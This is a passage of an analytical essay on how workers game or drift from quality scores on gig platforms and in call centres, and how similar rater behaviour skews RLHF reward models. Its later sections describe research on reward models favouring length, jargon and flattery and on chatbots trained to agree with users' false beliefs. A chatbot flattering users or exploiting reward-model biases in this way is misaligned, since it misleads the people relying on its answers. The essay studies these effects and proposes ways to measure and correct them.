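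The team's basic model has only two ratings, good and bad. Suppose, for example, that half of freelancers succeed on 80% of jobs and the other half on 20%. A successful job is worth $100 to the client, a failed one is worth nothing, and the next client pays whatever they expect the work to be worth.

If all clients are honest, a freelancer whose last rating was good earns $68 on the next job, and one whose last rating was bad earns $32. Suppose a client feels 40% of that $36 loss as their own and values telling the truth at $10. An honest bad rating costs this client $14.40, so they lie. But if every client lied about bad work, a good rating would carry no information and would be worth only $50. A bad rating would then cost the freelancer $18 and the client $7.20, which is less than the $10 the client places on honesty. If all clients were like this one, ratings would settle with about 56%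 of failed jobs rated bad.

So inflation limits itself in this model, because a good rating loses value when everyone has one. This fits awkwardly with the idea that bad ratings become ever harder to give, unless there are more than two possible ratings. Four stars can then become more damaging while five stars become less valuable, but the basic model can't show this.

In March 2015, the platform began showing the average of each freelancer's private scores on their profile. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given each one. The private scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. On average, the gap between the actual score and the score predicted from the comments widened by 0.13 points, on a scale that goes up to 10.

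The effect is small, but it suggests that anonymity alone doesn't stop inflation. Filippas and colleagues conclude that clients don't want to harm freelancers even when nobody can trace the rating. They also mention that freelancers may have begun telling clients how much the private score now mattered.

### When freelancers can't see how the score works

When nearly every freelancer on a platform has a perfect rating, the platform needs another way to tell them apart. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman studied a platform that had introduced a score calculated by a secret algorithm. He spent more than three years interviewing people, collecting documents and observing the platform as a registered user.

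Freelancers wanted to meet the algorithm's criteria but couldn't work out what they were. Some experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had recently fallen. Rahman's "invisible cage" is a form of control in which workers can't predict the criteria for success or when those criteria will change. In his 2024 book about high-skilled platform workers, *Inside the Invisible Cage*, he adds that companies can change the rules without giving workers notice, an explanation or a way to object.

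Interviews can show how people react to the secret score, but not whether it improved the work. A single combined score also gives people little to act on. A freelancer whose score drops from 95 to 88 may have annoyed a client, had bad luck or been affected by a change in the formula, and each calls for a different response.

The people who cut back may matter more for AI training. If raters worry about a score they don't understand, their safest choice is to skip difficult tasks. Hard legal questions, for example, then go to people who worry less about their scores or need the money too much to skip any, and they aren't necessarily the people who know the most law.

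### Replacing five stars with thumbs up or down

Ratings can also be unfair without being inflated. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) examines a home-services platform. JBHE's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* reports that the study covered nearly 70,000 ratings and that customers gave white workers an average of 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

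A difference of a tenth of a star or less can push a worker into a lower pay bracket, according to Rice Business, the business school where Jun teaches. This is how a gap of only 0.07 stars could reduce pay by 9%. For example, if a platform paid a higher rate above 4.75 stars, the average white worker would get it and the average non-white worker would not.

The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the racial gap disappeared for new workers. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* attributes this to a mild bias that many people have and may not be aware of. Such a customer can take one star off good work on a five-star scale, but few would give it a thumbs down, because that would mean calling good work bad.

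A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating also contains less information than a star rating. Suppose one worker satisfies 97% of customers and another satisfies 94%. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, a platform would need about 500 ratings per worker to tell them apart, and a plumber might take years to collect that many. Less information is lost if the alternative is a star rating that is nearly always five.

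The study doesn't cover raters, and reviewers may never learn a rater's race, but they do see how the rater writes. A reviewer might give four out of five to a correct analysis of tenancy law because the English is slightly awkward. If the vendor promotes people whose average is above 4.75, several such marks could keep a good lawyer from being promoted. Asking whether the analysis meets the rubric, yes or no, would give the reviewer less room to mark it down for awkward English. A vendor that needs finer distinctions could ask a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion.

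### Handling-time targets in call centres

Call centres are closer to AI training in one respect, because both the employer and the customer score the work. The usual measure of speed is average handling time, which is the total time an agent spends talking to callers, keeping them on hold and finishing the paperwork, divided by the number of calls. Managers watch it closely because labour is expensive. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, put staff and other capacity costs at 60% to 70% of operating expenses in most centres.

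Bain, Watson and colleagues (2002), in *Taylorism, targets and the pursuit of quantity and quality by call centre management*, link call-centre targets to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of timing and standardising each part of a job. *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres* (2002) found that targets were used throughout the work, and that managers increasingly used them to shape the quality of conversations as well as the number.

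Call-centre agents have several ways to meet a time target without working faster. TrainingZone describes agents who end calls before the customer has finished, tell people to ring back, or pass difficult calls to someone else. Call Centre Helper's *Understanding Call Avoidance in Contact Centres* lists similar tactics, including staying silent until the caller gives up. Both are trade publications that give examples instead of measurements, so they don't show how common these tactics are.

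*Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) has data on the crudest tactic, hanging up on customers. It covers every call to a small Israeli bank's call centre in 1999. From January to October, 7% of the calls that reached an agent lasted less than ten seconds. The manager discovered that most of these calls were short because agents hung up to get more rest. The bank took steps to stop this in October, and the share fell to 2% in the last two months of the year.

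About 450,000 callers asked for an agent that year, and about 80% got through. If the extra five percentage points were all deliberate, agents hung up on roughly 15,000 customers in ten months. Brown and colleagues say that pay schemes that put too much weight on short calls often cause this behaviour, but they don't say that this bank had one.

The bank's computers had recorded the length of every call, but the average would not have revealed much. If 5% of calls drop to almost nothing, average handling time falls by only about 5%, which looks like a modest gain in efficiency. A histogram of call lengths makes the cluster of very short calls visible. Vendors that time raters should check a histogram too, because a cluster of 20-second judgements on page-long answers would barely change the average.

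Less crude tactics can also take up more of the company's time than they save. Suppose one agent takes eight minutes per call and solves every problem. Another takes five minutes, but after 40% of calls, including repeat calls, the caller has to ring back. The second agent's average handling time is 38% lower, but each solved problem takes an average of 5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3 minutes. If colleagues take the repeat calls, the second agent still gets credit for the short first call.

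*Managing and measuring for value*, which draws on 12 case studies of leading call centres, concludes that call length measures only efficiency and that many centres mistake it for a sign of customer satisfaction. A more recent survey of 300 managers at British contact centres, conducted by MaxContact and reported by BTW Media, is consistent with this. It found that average handling time had stayed at 7.8 minutes over the past year while customers grew less satisfied. MaxContact sells software to these centres, so it benefits if managers think their present measures are inadequate.

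### Who cheats when pay depends on rank

Most studies of call centres have to infer cheating from unusual records. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, set up a job where they could observe it directly. They hired 81 people in Chicago to phone for donations to a charity for one shift. The call list contained past donors, who pledged money on 7.1% of calls, and strangers, who did so on 0.6%. The charity wanted to find new donors, so the instructions were to call everyone in order.

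Callers could save time by skipping a call to a stranger and making up a result, such as "no answer". They had no particular reason to expect the team to check their lists against the phone records.

| Pay per hour | Average cost per caller per hour | Callers | Share who faked at least one call to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $12 | 16 | 50% |
| $8, plus $8 for the better fundraiser in each pair | $12 | 16 | 94% |
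| $16, plus $8 for the better fundraiser in each pair | $20 | 32 | 69% |

The competition cost the same as flat pay and nearly doubled the share of people who faked calls. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Flory and colleagues also found that competition increased productivity, so an employer who looked only at the pledges might have considered it a success.

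They emphasise that the surprise raise in the last row reduced cheating. It did compared with the cheaper competition, but it cost $8 more per hour than flat pay, and the share who cheated was still higher than under flat pay. With so few people, the difference between 50% and 69% could be chance. Flat pay looks like better value if the aim is honest records.

The callers also limited how much they hurt their rivals. A caller who skipped a stranger could mark the list in a way that left the number for their rival to phone. In the cheaper competition, 63% of callers did this at least once, compared with 31% on flat pay. But hardly anyone crossed off past donors they hadn't reached, which would have hurt the rival much more.

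Half of the people on flat pay also faked a call, although all they gained was less work. Some of these cases may have been mistakes, but hourly pay like Mercor's probably doesn't remove the need to check whether people did what they recorded. A rater who ticks "citation verified" without opening the statute is doing much the same as these callers. If raters have to open sources through the vendor's own site, the vendor can compare the tick with the record of pages opened, without an expert.

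This was a single evening's work with almost no risk of punishment, so people with a long-term job to lose might behave better. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues changed how closely a company monitored its call-centre employees (*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, 2002). Many employees took advantage of weaker monitoring, but a substantial proportion did not, and how they responded was related to how well they felt the company treated them. A vendor that cuts pay or suspends people without explanation may therefore need to spend more on checks.

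### Scored recordings, customer surveys and software

Supervisors usually judge the quality of a call by listening to a recording and scoring it against a checklist. In Information Age's *Giving contact centres the human touch*, one American agent said that a score below 85% counted as "poor quality" and could lead to "corrective action".

Most contact centres monitor fewer than six calls per agent each month, according to Call Centre Helper. An agent who spends 120 hours a month on 7.8-minute calls handles about 920, so six is less than 1% of them. If six calls are monitored, an agent who handles one call in five badly has a 26% chance that none of the bad calls is included. For an agent who handles one in 20 badly, the chance that at least one bad call is included is also about 26%.

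Software can remove this kind of luck by transcribing and scoring every call, but any bias in the software then affects every call. Suppose an agent's calls deserve an average score of 87%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the pass mark is 85%. If a fair supervisor scores six calls a month, the agent will fall below the mark in about 34% of months. If software scores 900 calls a month fairly, this will almost never happen. But if the software transcribes the agent's accent poorly and takes three points off each call as a result, the agent will fail in about 99% of months. The score will also look reliable, because it hardly changes from month to month.

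A company can check for this by having people rescore a random sample of calls and comparing the average change in score between groups of agents. The same check would work for an AI judge that scores explanations written by raters in their second language.

Customer surveys keep the supervisor's taste out of the score, but their results depend on who answers. Filippas and colleagues cite research on eBay in which dissatisfied users often left no feedback. Agents can make this problem worse if they can influence who gets the survey. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 callers are satisfied. If the agent offers the survey to all 80 but to only ten of the other 20, and everyone who gets it responds, the satisfaction score rises from 80% to 89% with no improvement in service. How often agents do this is unclear. A simple remedy is to have a computer choose callers at random after they hang up.

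Raters can similarly choose which tasks count toward their score if a project lets them skip some. Say a rater gets 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones right, and half of the tasks are hard. Their accuracy is 75% if they do everything, and 80% if they skip half of the hard ones. A vendor can correct for this by scoring easy and hard tasks separately, or by requiring everyone to complete every task in a small random set.

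### What carries over to AI training

| | Gig platforms | Call centres | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the score | The customer, often combined with others by an algorithm | A timer, a supervisor or software, and some customers | Gold questions, other raters, reviewers and AI judges |
| How much work it covers | Most jobs, if customers respond (82% on the freelance platform) | Time on every call, but quality often on fewer than six calls a month | From a few test questions to an AI check on every task |
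| What a low score costs | Fewer jobs, lower pay or a closed account | A warning, retraining or the job | An unpaid task, suspension or removal |
| Whether the true result becomes visible | Often, and usually soon | Often, when the customer rings back | Rarely |
| Whether workers can appeal | Depends on the platform and the country | Usually through a supervisor, with rights that depend on the employer | Depends on the vendor and the country, and workers report weak processes |

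The fourth row seems the most important to me. A passenger knows whether the ride arrived. A bank customer whose problem isn't solved will probably ring again, and the company can trace the second call to the agent who took the first. If a rater approves an answer that gives a tenant the wrong deadline, and the tenant later misses the real one, the tenant doesn't know the rater exists. The AI company can't trace the mistake to the rater either, because of the attribution problem.

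This is a difference of degree, since a passenger can't tell whether the driver's brakes are worn, and someone who gets bad tax advice by phone may not find out for a year. But call centres have an easily collected measure of failure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A vendor's nearest equivalent would be to set aside a random sample of finished tasks and examine them much more thoroughly a few months later.

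Findings about rating inflation on gig platforms are harder to apply to people who review AI training feedback. Gig customers gain from avoiding conflict and lose nothing if their ratings are too generous. Reviewers are strangers to most raters and get paid to find faults, so guilt and fear of complaints should affect them less. But they have other reasons to be lenient, such as time targets. Suppose approving a task takes four minutes and rejecting it takes ten, because a rejection needs a written explanation. A reviewer who must average six minutes per task can then reject at most a third of tasks without missing the target, even if half of them are bad.

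Reviewers can also face pressure to be strict. If senior reviewers punish missed errors more than unfair rejections, a reviewer who is unsure will reject the work. So we can't tell from the rise in freelance ratings whether a vendor's review scores will drift, or in which direction.

Filippas and colleagues' method should transfer better than their result. A vendor could ask reviewers for a second, confidential grade on a sample of tasks and promise that it won't affect anyone's pay, including the reviewer's. If the official grades rise over several months while the confidential ones for the same tasks stay flat, the reviewers have probably become more lenient in public. If both rise, the work may have improved or the reviewers' private standards may have slipped, and the vendor would still need blind rescoring to tell which. The vendor would also have to keep its promise, given what happened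 to the freelance platform's private scores once they appeared on people's profiles.

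## What gamed and drifting scores do to the trained model

A gamed or drifting quality score changes who does the labeling, how they label and which of their labels reach the AI company. The effect on the trained model depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer the better of two answers to the tenant's question. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round gives the reward gap that best fits a given share of labels:

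reward gap = ln(share / (1 − share))

For 80%, the gap is 1.39 points. The table shows what happens if careful raters supply only 70% of the labels.

| Source of the other 30% of labels | Share choosing the better answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| More careful raters | 80% | 1.39 |
| Coin flips | 71% | 0.90 |
| People who report the opposite of what they think | 62% | 0.49 |
| People who always pick the longer answer, when it is the better one | 86% | 1.82 |
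| People who always pick the longer answer, when it is the worse one | 56% | 0.24 |

Raters who choose at random shrink the gap between the better and worse answers, but the better answer still scores higher as long as some raters pay attention. When some raters pick by length, the gap also depends on which answer is longer. A reward model can reproduce the last two rows exactly by giving an answer 1.03 points for being better and 0.79 for being longer, so it learns a bonus for length.

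On close pairs, that bonus can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer the better answer, which is also the shorter one. That answer gets 57% of the labels if the other raters flip coins, but only 42% if they pick the longer answer. With 25 labels, the majority would choose the wrong answer about 24% of the time with coin flips and 79% with length-picking. With 1,000 labels, it would almost never be wrong with coin flips and almost always wrong with length-picking. Real pairs seldom get more than a few labels, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, so a larger dataset has much the same effect as more labels per pair.

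When some raters flip coins, more data doesn't restore the full gap of 1.39, but the smaller gap still ranks the answers correctly. A company that knew the effort rate was 70% could also calculate the true share from the 71%, as (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.80.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to raters under sustained stress. If stress shifts many raters' choices in the same direction, averaging won't remove the shift even when they work independently, and neither will checks based on agreement. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and notes that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare answers.

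### Guessing, sabotage and copied labels

When raters guess the majority answer, preferences look more certain than they are. If people really split 70 to 30 in favour of long answers, honest labels give a reward gap of 0.85. If every rater guesses the majority, the labels are unanimous and no finite gap fits them best, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

Sabotage does little harm if it is rare and evenly spread. If 1% of labels come from someone who deliberately chooses the worse answer, like one of the contractors Cox interviewed, the gap falls from 1.39 to about 1.35. It does more harm in a narrow subject with few raters. If such a person supplied 60% of the labels on one country's tenancy law, only 44% of labels would favour the better answer, and the reward model would learn to score bad advice above good.

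Labels copied from a chatbot have the same effect as labels picked by length, except that they favour the chatbot's preferences instead of longer answers. Suppose 30% of labels come from a chatbot that prefers the better answer in 90% of pairs, and the rest come from careful raters who choose the better answer 80% of the time. The better answer then gets 86% of the labels in the pairs the chatbot gets right and 56% in the other pairs, or 83% overall. Careful raters alone would give 80%, so copying can make the data look cleaner while concentrating the errors in the pairs the chatbot gets wrong. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates an AI labeller similarly, by adding a fixed bias to the true reward. If that bias is as strong as the true preference and unrelated to it, the labeller gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, and asking it again gives the same wrong answers.

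An accepted stumper with a wrong reference answer is systematic too, because a correct answer to that question will always earn a low grade.

### How training enlarges a small bias

When a chatbot trains on a reward model's scores, a modest bias can become much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. For any two answers to a prompt, it gives

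odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

where β (beta) is how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards.

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. If 30% of labels come from people who always pick the longer answer, and the rest come from careful raters with no preference, the longer answer wins 65% of the time, a gap of 0.62. A chatbot that began by writing both equally often would write the longer one 65% of the time with β at 1, 78% with β at 2 and 96% with β at 5.

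This also means that honest labels can lead to one-sided behaviour, so such behaviour doesn't prove that raters gamed anything. With β at 2, for example, a chatbot trained on a genuine 70 to 30 preference for long answers writes them 84% of the time.

### What experiments with noisy labels found

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the best-known experiment on random errors, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a model with 770 million parameters to generate eight answers to each prompt for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. They paired the answers and used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to determine the true winner of each pair. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels, trained the smaller model on them by direct preference optimization, and counted how often it beat its starting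 version according to the same reward model.

| Share of labels that were wrong | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Each extra 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons |
| 50% | The trained model lost more often than it won |

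These results suggest that training can still work despite a lot of random carelessness. A random guess between two answers is wrong half the time, so if careful labels are always right, 45% noise corresponds to raters guessing on 90% of their tasks.

Gao and colleagues also tried three kinds of error. They flipped labels at random, flipped them more often on close pairs, and added random error to the rewards before choosing a winner. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters and the type doesn't. Their results don't support extending this to shortcuts, because none of the three errors favours a feature such as length. The models were also small by today's standards, and no people judged the results.

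*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar resilience in reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was about 80% with 25% of labels replaced by random ones, 76% with half replaced, and 53% with all replaced, where guessing would score 50%. As the share of random labels rose from 25% to 50%, accuracy on safety questions barely changed, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 72% to 62%. If that pattern holds more widely, careless raters do the most damage on the hard expert work that AI companies now pay the most for.

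Real datasets may be as noisy as the data in these experiments. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, are noisy. Many of these labels may just reflect different tastes. If people split 61 to 39 on a typical pair, 39% of honest labels would contradict the majority.

Research on strategic raters is mostly theoretical. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines methods that combine the preferences of different people or groups. It proves that people can gain by misreporting what they like, and that in the worst case one person can do unlimited damage. In its example, someone who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates how much they care about a feature that matters to nobody. But contracted raters usually want to keep the work, not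 change the chatbot, so the more realistic worry is that many of them will adopt the same shortcut for the same reward.

### Length and flattery in preference data

People choose longer answers more often, though the raw difference in length can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several datasets in which longer answers win more often, and earlier work showing that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. The calculation with β would predict this amplification.

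People often have good reason to rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, so a preference for length isn't always a bias, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. It becomes a problem when the extra length adds nothing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) isolates this problem by giving reward models three answers to a school maths question: a short correct one, a padded correct one and a wrong one. The aim is that padding alone should never make a wrong answer win.

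Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features in much the same way. They used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of original and rewritten answers, with three judgements per pair. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

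The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39% of pairs, and on more than half of those about jargon or vagueness. The models scored answers with lists higher 89.5% of the time. In a sample of 2,500 examples from their training data, when only one answer had a list, that answer had won 65.5% of the time.

Some of that increase is arithmetic. A win rate of 65.5% becomes a reward gap of 0.64, and anything that always picks the higher reward will choose the list whenever two answers are otherwise equal. The human judges also liked lists, so the preference for lists may be genuine. Jargon is more worrying because the reward models favoured it far more than the human judges did, even though it won only 54.4% of the time in the training sample.

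Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, vague or otherwise altered answer was labelled worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that changing the labels changes the bias. But the correction went too far for flattery and lists, where disagreement rose by about four or five percentage points.

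For flattery, Shapira and colleagues prove which labels cause the trouble. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct them. If the reward model can fit the labels exactly, it will favour agreement on average when

average of ln(P / (1 − P)) > 0

where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in each pair. This isn't the same as raters preferring agreement in most pairs. If 60% prefer it in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% do in the tenth, the average is slightly below zero. A few falsehoods so blatant that nearly everyone rejects them can therefore offset many mild preferences for flattery.

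They also tested the effect on behaviour. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the kept answer agreed with the mistake more often on the prompts where agreeing had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

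Much of this evidence doesn't come from contracted raters. The judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were mostly crowdworkers on Prolific, and the reward models were trained on a pool of public datasets, so nobody can trace the skew to a vendor's workforce. Chatbot Arena, where controlling for length changes the ranking of models considerably, collects votes from visitors to its website. Shapira and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 account of a flattering version of ChatGPT, in which OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

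Users also reward length and flattery, even though they have no quality score to protect, so gaming can't be the only cause of these biases. A score that rewards raters for guessing the majority answer or pleasing a reviewer would probably strengthen the biases, but no study cited here measures by how much.

### When old and new labels go into one dataset

Drift can make two sets of good labels cancel out when they are pooled, even if every rater followed the instructions they had. Suppose a client asks for short answers in its January guidelines, and 80% of labels favour the short answer. In June, the client issues new guidelines asking for thorough answers, and 80% of labels favour the long one. If the company pools equal numbers of labels from each month, the split is 50 to 50 and the reward gap between short and long answers is zero. If three-quarters of the labels are from January, the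 reward model scores short answers 0.62 points higher, contrary to the June guidelines.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard training treats such changes as noise and gives old labels the same weight as new ones. They instead multiply each label's weight by a number γ (gamma), between zero and one, for each period of its age. If γ is 0.8 per month, January's labels count for about a third as much as June's. In the equal mixture, 65% of the weighted labels then favour the long answer, a gap of 0.63 in the right direction.

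Son and colleagues report that discounting worked better than ordinary training when preferences changed and about as well when they didn't. They simulated the changes, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, so nobody knows how well discounting would work on drift at a vendor. It also discounts every old label equally, even though the guidelines on length may have changed while the rule against fake statutes stayed the same. If a vendor recorded which version of the guidelines each rater used, the AI company could discard only the labels that no longer apply.

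When reviewers' standards drift, training on their grades can bias a reward model against one chatbot's style. Suppose reviewers give answers an average of 4.0 out of 5 in January, then become stricter and give equally good answers an average of 3.5 in June. If the June answers come from a newer chatbot, a reward model trained on both months can learn to score the newer chatbot's style half a point lower. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem.

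### What disappears with low-agreement tasks

A company may try to clean its data by collecting three labels per pair and keeping only the pairs where all three match. If people split 60 to 40, all three choose the more popular answer 21.6% of the time and the other answer 6.4% of the time. The company therefore keeps 28% of these pairs, and the popular answer wins in 77% of them. The reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.22, exactly three times its true size. Requiring k matching labels multiplies every gap by k.

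By comparison, the filter keeps 73% of pairs if people split 90 to 10. It therefore removes most of the cases where people have different tastes, and exaggerates the agreement on those it keeps. It also doesn't remove shortcuts. In the earlier example, the bonus for length rises from 0.79 to 2.36, and the reward for quality rises in proportion.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's early research selected crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, rather than by agreement. The company let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. This keeps more minority opinions, but also more errors.

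Removing inconsistent raters can also change the average opinion, as it did with the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. Personal characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't easily screen for it when recruiting. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Repairing the data or the training

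The simplest repair is to delete suspicious pairs. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels had a high estimated chance of being right. This helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though a strict threshold removed over half of the data, but it did not help when every label was equally likely to be flipped. They estimated these chances with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, which no real company could do.

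In a more realistic comparison, Yeh and Li (2025, *Clean First, Align Later*) applied 13 cleaning methods to four public datasets, trained the model Llama 3 8B on each version, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the average score was lower than with no cleaning.

The only method that raised the trained model's score on all four datasets was deleting a pair when more than half of a panel of six reward models disagreed with its label. Reversing those labels instead lowered the score on three of the four. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where close pairs are common, deletion raised the average from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversal cut it to 3.2. A disputed label is often a matter of taste, so reversing it can replace a person's real opinion with a model's prediction. Deletion's gains may be partly circular, since the panel and the final judge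 were all reward models and may all favor longer responses.

Another approach keeps the labels and changes the training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a version of direct preference optimization for labels that have flipped at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

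The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and ε (epsilon) is the share of labels that flipped. If 30% of labels are coin flips, ε is 0.15, and the correction turns the observed 71% back into 80%. The correction fails when ε is 0.5, because the labels then contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The correction makes things worse when raters are using a shortcut. If 30% of raters pick by length and the company assumes that 10% of labels were flipped at random, the gaps change from 1.82 and 0.24 to 2.94 and 0.30, and the bonus for length rises from 0.79 to 1.32. This happens because the method treats the remaining disagreement as noise and subtracts it, although much of it came from people who had read the answers.

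Researchers could easily miss this problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard robustness test as swapping the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. A method can do well on that test and still fail when raters share a habit.

Methods that estimate each rater's reliability address the problem more directly. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods treat a three-to-two vote like a five-to-zero vote. They estimate reliability with a procedure like Dawid and Skene's, then give more weight to pairs where reliable raters agree. They report better results than standard training. The adjustment is mild, since a split vote always keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one under their formula. It also shares a weakness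 with the Dawid-Skene method. If most raters use the same shortcut, they look reliable and their unanimous votes count the most.

*RE-PO* (2025) offers a proof that such estimates can recover raters' true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model already matches people's true preferences, which is what the company is trying to achieve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the common version uses the same single number for a rater across all kinds of task. These methods also require a record of who gave each label, which a vendor may not pass on.

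Correcting for length directly requires somebody to have noticed the problem, and the correction can overshoot. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two such methods weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others, because reward models rely on several related cues. A chatbot that is no longer rewarded for padding may instead be rewarded for lists or flattery. It therefore seems better to keep the shortcut out of the data, by using gold questions in which the longer answer is wrong, than to estimate its size afterwards.

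### From a rater's score to a chatbot's behaviour

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A score changes how raters work | Scale AI's raters picked the longest option and stayed above the quality threshold; callers competing for a bonus faked more calls | Shown in individual cases, but not how common it is among raters |
| Shortcuts change the labels | Scale AI's audit found a drop in quality | Shown in one case, with no published figures on the size of the drop |
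| Biased labels change the reward model | Bharadwaj and colleagues added corrective labels and the bias shrank | Shown for public datasets |
| A biased reward model changes the chatbot | Shapira and colleagues predicted where flattery would rise or fall | Shown for flattery with public reward models |
| A vendor's scoring rule changes a finished chatbot | None published | Inferred from the other links |

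A large vendor and an AI company could run the missing experiment together fairly easily. They could randomly assign raters to two scoring rules, such as one that rewards agreement and one that doesn't, give both groups the same pairs, and train a separate model on each group's labels. People who took no part in the labelling and had no score to protect would then judge the two models. Because the experiment compares whole groups, nobody would have to trace the effect of any single rater.
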